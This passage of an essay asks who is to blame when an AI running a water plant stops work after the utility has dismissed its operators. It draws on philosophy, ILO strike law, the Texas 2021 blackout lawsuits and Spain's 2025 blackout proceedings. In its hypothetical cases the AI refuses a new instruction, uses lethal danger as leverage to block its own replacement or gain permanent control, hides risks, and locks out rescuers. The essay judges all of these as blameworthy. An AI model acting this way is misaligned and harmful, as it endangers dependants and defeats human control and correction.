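A refusing AI might meet those conditions. Suppose it writes in its log that the tanks will be empty in a day, that nobody can replace it, and that it is stopping because it objects to a new instruction. A person who wrote that and walked out would be to blame. One objection is that the AI didn't choose the training that gave it its aims, but people don't choose their upbringing either. A more serious problem is that nobody knows whether such a system understands or experiences anything in the way that blame seems to require, and the answer may differ between systems.

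Even if the AI is to blame, that does not excuse the utility, because two people can each be fully to blame for the same death. Blaming only the AI would also benefit its owners, who could delete it, buy another and continue without operators.

If the AI can't be to blame, perhaps nobody is. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this is a general problem with machines that learn:

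1. It is fair to hold makers or operators responsible for a machine only if they can predict what it will do.
2. A learning machine's behaviour changes with experience, so in principle neither of them can predict it.
3. Society must therefore give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

The book chapter *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that using autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap. There is hardly any gap in the water case, because the managers knew that every machine stops sometimes, even though they couldn't predict when or why the AI would stop. Similarly, an architect who leaves out fire escapes can be responsible for deaths in a fire without having known how it would start. Matthias's argument is stronger for harm that comes from what the AI does, such as a slow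 change in chemical dosing that nobody had reason to expect.

### The utility that dismissed its operators

The utility chose to dismiss its 30 operators and kept the savings. If each operator cost $100,000 a year, all 30 cost $3 million, or $15 per home. Keeping six in reserve would have cost $3 per home a year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks the difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter in itself, but that it is worse to bring about a harm that was easy to avoid. By that standard the utility did badly, because it could easily have kept a reserve.

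McMahan's test would hardly help the utility defend itself. The utility could argue that it provided the operators and had to keep paying them, so by dismissing them it only withdrew its own protection and, at most, let people die. But McMahan and his critics agree that a mother who doesn't feed her baby acts wrongly, even though she lets it die rather than kills it, because she has a duty to look after it. A water utility has a comparable duty to customers who can't get tap water from anybody else.

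The 1993 version of the test also requires that the person who withdraws the aid did not cause the victim's need for it. The utility fails this condition when it switches off the AI, because its customers needed the AI only after the utility had dismissed everyone else who could do the job.

A better defence is that the AI saved lives, but this works only if the utility couldn't afford both the AI and a crew, or spent the $3 million on something that saved more people than a crew would have, such as replacing lead pipes. Suppose the AI caught contamination that tired operators would have missed, and so prevented three deaths a year. Over five years that is 15 lives saved against ten lost. But dismissing the operators didn't save those 15, so the utility could have kept a crew alongside the AI and saved all 25.

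### The supplier, the regulator and the customers

The supplier knew more than the utility about how the AI could fail, and may have known that one fault could stop it at dozens of plants. If it also marketed the AI as a replacement for operators, it helped to create the danger. The supplier can reply that it dismissed nobody and that the utility was free to keep a crew. That defence is reasonable if it gave clear warnings and sold a product that staff could bypass, but weak if it advertised the savings on staff and kept quiet about the outages.

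A regulator can see risks that no single utility can, such as forty plants relying on one AI system. It can also make every utility keep a crew, so that none gains an advantage by dismissing its own. The objection to holding the regulator responsible is that it didn't decide to dismiss the crews and may have had no power to stop it. Many regulators also have too few engineers to check each plant. A regulator is most clearly at fault if it could have required a tested fallback but approved the dismissals without asking for one.

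Blaming the customers is the weakest of the answers, except perhaps where they voted on the cuts after a public debate about the risk. They wanted lower bills and got them, and in a city-owned utility they elected the people in charge. But nobody asked them whether they would give up the operators to save $15 a year, and most would never have heard about it. The ten people who died were also customers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* argues that making a whole group liable for what some members did doesn't suit modern industrial societies, which lack the necessary cohesion.

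### When everyone had a hand in it

The remaining answer, that all of them share the blame, is probably true, but it can leave everyone feeling innocent. If 50 people contributed to ten deaths and divided the blame equally, each would be responsible for a fifth of a death.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole. He wanted to judge each person by whether they helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted willingly and knowingly.

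At the water utility, the finance director who proposed the dismissals and the board members who approved them helped to cause the deaths. So did an engineer who certified, without checking, that the plant could run by hand. A clerk who sent out the dismissal letters played a part but had no real say. The engineer's wrongdoing doesn't reduce the board's blame, because blame isn't a fixed quantity.

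A director who signs off the dismissals can't escape blame with the common excuse that somebody else would have done it, even if the board would have found a replacement who would sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which an assassin shoots a victim while a second assassin waits to fire if the first hesitates. The first assassin still killed the victim, even though the victim would have died either way.

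The blame may also fall on the wrong person. Suppose the utility kept one technician, untrained in running the plant, on the night shift to watch the AI. After the deaths, investigators find that the technician took 20 minutes to report the first alarm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest the controls takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

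Elish's worry is almost the opposite of Matthias's, because here somebody does get blamed. The remedy is to ask what the technician could have changed. If reporting the alarm immediately would still have left the city without water for a week, the delay was a mistake but had almost nothing to do with the deaths.

### What labour law requires

Labour law has long dealt with people who stop doing work that lives depend on. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions take part, has a committee that hears complaints about limits on the right to strike. The ILO's 2006 *Digest of decisions and principles of the Freedom of Association Committee* collects the committee's rulings.

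Governments may restrict or ban strikes in essential services "in the strict sense", meaning those whose interruption would "endanger the life, personal safety or health" of all or part of the population. The threat must be clear and imminent, and economic damage alone is not enough. The committee's examples include hospitals, electricity, water supply, telephones and air traffic control. Some workers in these services should still keep their right to strike, such as hospital gardeners.

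A service that isn't on the list can become essential if a strike lasts long enough or spreads far enough to endanger people. The committee has repeated this in later cases, according to the IOE, the international employers' organisation. In effect, this is a rule about buffer time. For instance, the committee doesn't count fuel delivery as essential, but a hospital running on generators may need a delivery within two days.

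The committee accepts two kinds of minimum service during a strike. A *minimum safety service* keeps enough staff at work to protect people and equipment on the site and prevent accidents. A *minimum operational service* maintains enough of the service to meet users' basic needs. This is much the same as the distinction between equipment safety and the safety of dependants.

Employers, unions and the authorities should help decide the minimum, and an independent body should settle disputes. That way the minimum isn't so large that the strike has no effect. Workers who lose the right to strike should get fast, impartial arbitration in return, and their employers should lose the right to lock them out.

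In May 2026 the International Court of Justice advised, by ten votes to four, that a 1948 ILO convention protects the right to strike. UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (2026) reports that the court expressly left open the scope and conditions of the right. So the opinion, which isn't binding, doesn't change the rules on minimum service.

These rules all depend on there being workers who can provide the minimum service. Suppose six of the utility's 30 operators were enough to keep safe water flowing. If all 30 had gone on strike, the government could have required six of them to stay at work. After the dismissals, the government has no operators it can call on. The rules don't forbid the dismissals, because they cover strikes and not redundancies. But in a country that imposes a minimum service, the utility has permanently removed the minimum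 staffing that its operators could not lawfully have withdrawn for even a day. This is probably the strongest argument for putting most of the blame on the utility.

The government could instead require the AI to maintain a minimum service. That might limit a refusal, if the AI complied, but it would not help in a crash or an ordered shutdown. The utility would still need people, including someone who knew how small a crew could safely run the plant, and the operators who knew this had been dismissed.

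### Notice, demands, advice and warnings

Changing the details of the case changes who is to blame.

**The AI gives 72 hours' notice.** Suppose the utility's former operators need 60 hours to return and relearn the plant. Without notice, the tanks run dry after 24 hours, 36 hours before the operators are ready. With 72 hours' notice, the operators are ready 12 hours before the AI stops. If the utility does nothing with that time, it bears nearly all the blame. But if training a crew takes two weeks, the water still runs out, after 96 hours instead of 24, though the extra time helps the utility and hospitals move patients and hire tankers. If the AI knew the notice was too short to prevent deaths, it could not claim that it had done enough.

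The AI might stop work to win a demand, such as making the utility drop a plan to replace it. Strikers do the same, and their strikes also hurt outsiders. *The right to strike* (2023), from an ILO survey, notes that third parties sometimes feel they are the victims. The AI's stoppage is worse because it uses the danger to people's lives as leverage. If the AI kept drinkable water flowing and refused only to do the billing, it would still put pressure on the utility without threatening anyone's life.

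The utility could have ended the stoppage by giving in, so it may share some blame if the demand was trivial. It is much less to blame if the demand was to give the AI permanent control of the plant.

**If the AI recommended the dismissals**, it helped to create the need that it later failed to meet. Persson and Savulescu describe how McMahan would judge somebody who infects a victim with a deadly disease, keeps the victim alive for a while and then stops. Stopping only lets the victim die, but it turns the earlier infection into a killing. An AI that advised the dismissals and then refused to work would be in a similar position. The big difference is that people read its advice and could have rejected it. The managers remain responsible for their decision, but if the AI hid the risk, they have a partial excuse, as they would with a dishonest consultant. The supplier would also have to explain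 why its product recommended removing the only alternative to itself.

If somebody had warned the utility, it can't claim ignorance, and it must also answer for what it decided after the warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a person who put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who drinks from it every afternoon. Staying silent isn't quite the same as poisoning somebody, but it seems much worse than failing to help a stranger. A utility is in much the same position if it learns that its dismissals have left the city in danger and it can still rehire. The warning has to be specific enough for a manager to act on, such as "Nobody on the night shift can start pump three" rather than "AI carries risks."

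### Is a lethal stoppage violent?

Whether a stoppage is violent does not determine who is to blame for it. Someone who shoots an attacker in self-defence is violent but may be blameless. A mother who starves her baby uses no force, but hardly anyone would excuse her.

If violence means using physical force to hurt somebody, an AI that simply stops is not violent, however many people die. The peace researcher Johan Galtung defined violence much more broadly, to include social arrangements that do people avoidable harm. By that definition the stoppage may well be violent, but so are the dismissals that made it lethal and much ordinary poverty. The broad definition therefore can't be used to single out whoever stopped the AI.

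It is more useful to distinguish stopping from obstructing. An AI that stops and leaves the controls open has only withdrawn its own work. If it also changes the passwords or shuts valves that a crew is trying to open, most people would call that an attack, because it is interfering with somebody else's rescue, like the enemy who pulls away the firefighter's net.

A stoppage can involve no force and still not be nonviolent in the sense protesters usually mean, which is refusing to win by hurting people. An AI does not meet that standard if it stops work knowing that nobody can take over and counts on the deaths to get its way. The same refusal could be peaceful if a crew were standing by.

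### The Texas lawsuits

Texas courts have considered who is liable for deaths in a real stoppage. After the deadly blackouts of February 2021, thousands of people sued the companies that run the state's power system and have mostly lost.

ERCOT, the grid operator, had ordered the power cuts. In June 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled five to four that nobody could sue it, according to The Texas Tribune's *ERCOT can't be sued over power grid failures during 2021 winter storm* (2023). The court gave ERCOT the same immunity as a government agency because it provides "an essential governmental service". Under the ILO's rules, providing an essential service can also be a reason to deny workers the right to strike.

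The generating companies, many of whose plants had failed in the cold, won on different grounds. In December 2023 a Houston appeals court held that the claims against them had "no basis in law or fact", according to The Texas Lawbook. Generators sell their power into a wholesale market, and the court found they had no common-law duty to supply homes or businesses directly, as Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm that represented them, explains. On 27 March 2026 the Texas Supreme Court let that decision stand, which ended the cases of tens of thousands of residents and small businesses. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the court gave no reasons and that four of its nine justices took no part.

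The utilities that own the local wires decided which districts lost power. They argued that they had followed the orders and rules of ERCOT and the state regulator, according to The Texas Lawbook. The Texas Supreme Court also threw out most of the claims against them. RTO Insider's *Texas Supreme Court Dismisses Bulk of Winter Storm Uri Claims* reports that the customers had not adequately shown intentional negligence.

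This is a legal version of the problem of many hands. One organisation had immunity, another group had no duty to the victims, and a third was following orders. Each defence may be sound in law, but together they left the families with almost nobody to sue. An AI supplier that contracts with the utility, not its customers, might well argue, as the generators did, that it owed those customers no duty. A court can find that a company owed no legal duty without deciding whether it behaved well, so the rulings don't show that nobody was to blame.

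The Texas legislature has since required power companies to prepare better for extreme weather. Sandie Haverlah, president of the Texas Consumer Association, told The Texas Tribune that this amounted to admitting the companies had been at fault. The new requirement might instead mean only that the old rules were too weak. Either way, a law that defines the companies' duty in advance would help the next victims more than another lawsuit under the old rules.

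### Spain's proceedings over the 2025 blackout

In a March 2026 report, Spain's competition and energy regulator, the CNMC, named no culprits but concluded that the tools to prevent the blackout had existed at the time, according to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026). On 17 April the CNMC opened its first 20 cases. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, is accused of a "very serious" breach in how it scheduled the mix of power stations for the day of the blackout and faces a fine of up to €60 million, as Telecinco's *Red Eléctrica se enfrenta a una sanción de hasta 60 millones* (2026) reports. The other 19 cases, for "serious" breaches, concern power plants belonging to companies such as Iberdrola, Endesa, Naturgy and Repsol.

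The charges in these cases are for breaking the rules of the electricity sector, so a fine would not mean that the company caused the blackout or decide who is responsible for the deaths. CNMC (2026) explains that the blackout had many causes and that the alleged breaches do not by themselves make any company its origin. Some of the cases concern other days. The cases are easier to prove because the CNMC only has to show that a company broke a rule, not how the breach led to a blackout and then to somebody's death.

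By early December 2026 there were more than sixty cases, three of them very serious. The CNMC had calculated the first fines, for minor breaches, and was preparing to send them to the companies, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). The fines were not yet final. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that the regulator expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and leave Red Eléctrica's until last. The CNMC allows itself up to 18 months for the most serious cases, so Red Eléctrica's could last until October 2027.

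In November 2026 the CNMC cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for running the system in 2025 by 84%, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). The cut was for heavy use of gas plants to steady the grid and for forecasting errors, not for the blackout itself.

According to González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, the regulator also found that nobody had ever fully tested the fallback, the process for restoring Spain's power. It told Red Eléctrica to keep closer control of the power stations that would carry it out. Several black starts failed that day. Red Eléctrica bears some responsibility for those failures, but so do the authorities that could have insisted on a full test.

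The Spanish government may also bear some responsibility. On 1 October 2026 the European Commission began proceedings against Spain, France and Belgium for not submitting updated plans for electricity emergencies. The plans were due by 5 January, less than nine months after the whole of mainland Spain lost power. El Español's *Bruselas expedienta a España por carecer de un plan de preparación* (2026) reports that the three governments had two months to reply, and that the Commission could eventually take them to court.

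Even the largest possible fine might not persuade a utility to keep its fallback. Suppose a standby crew costs €1 million a year and is needed once in 50 years. If the utility were fined €60 million each time it needed a crew and didn't have one, the fines would average €1.2 million a year, slightly more than the crew costs. But if the utility thought it had less than an 83% chance (1 / 1.2) of paying the full fine, dismissing the crew would look cheaper.
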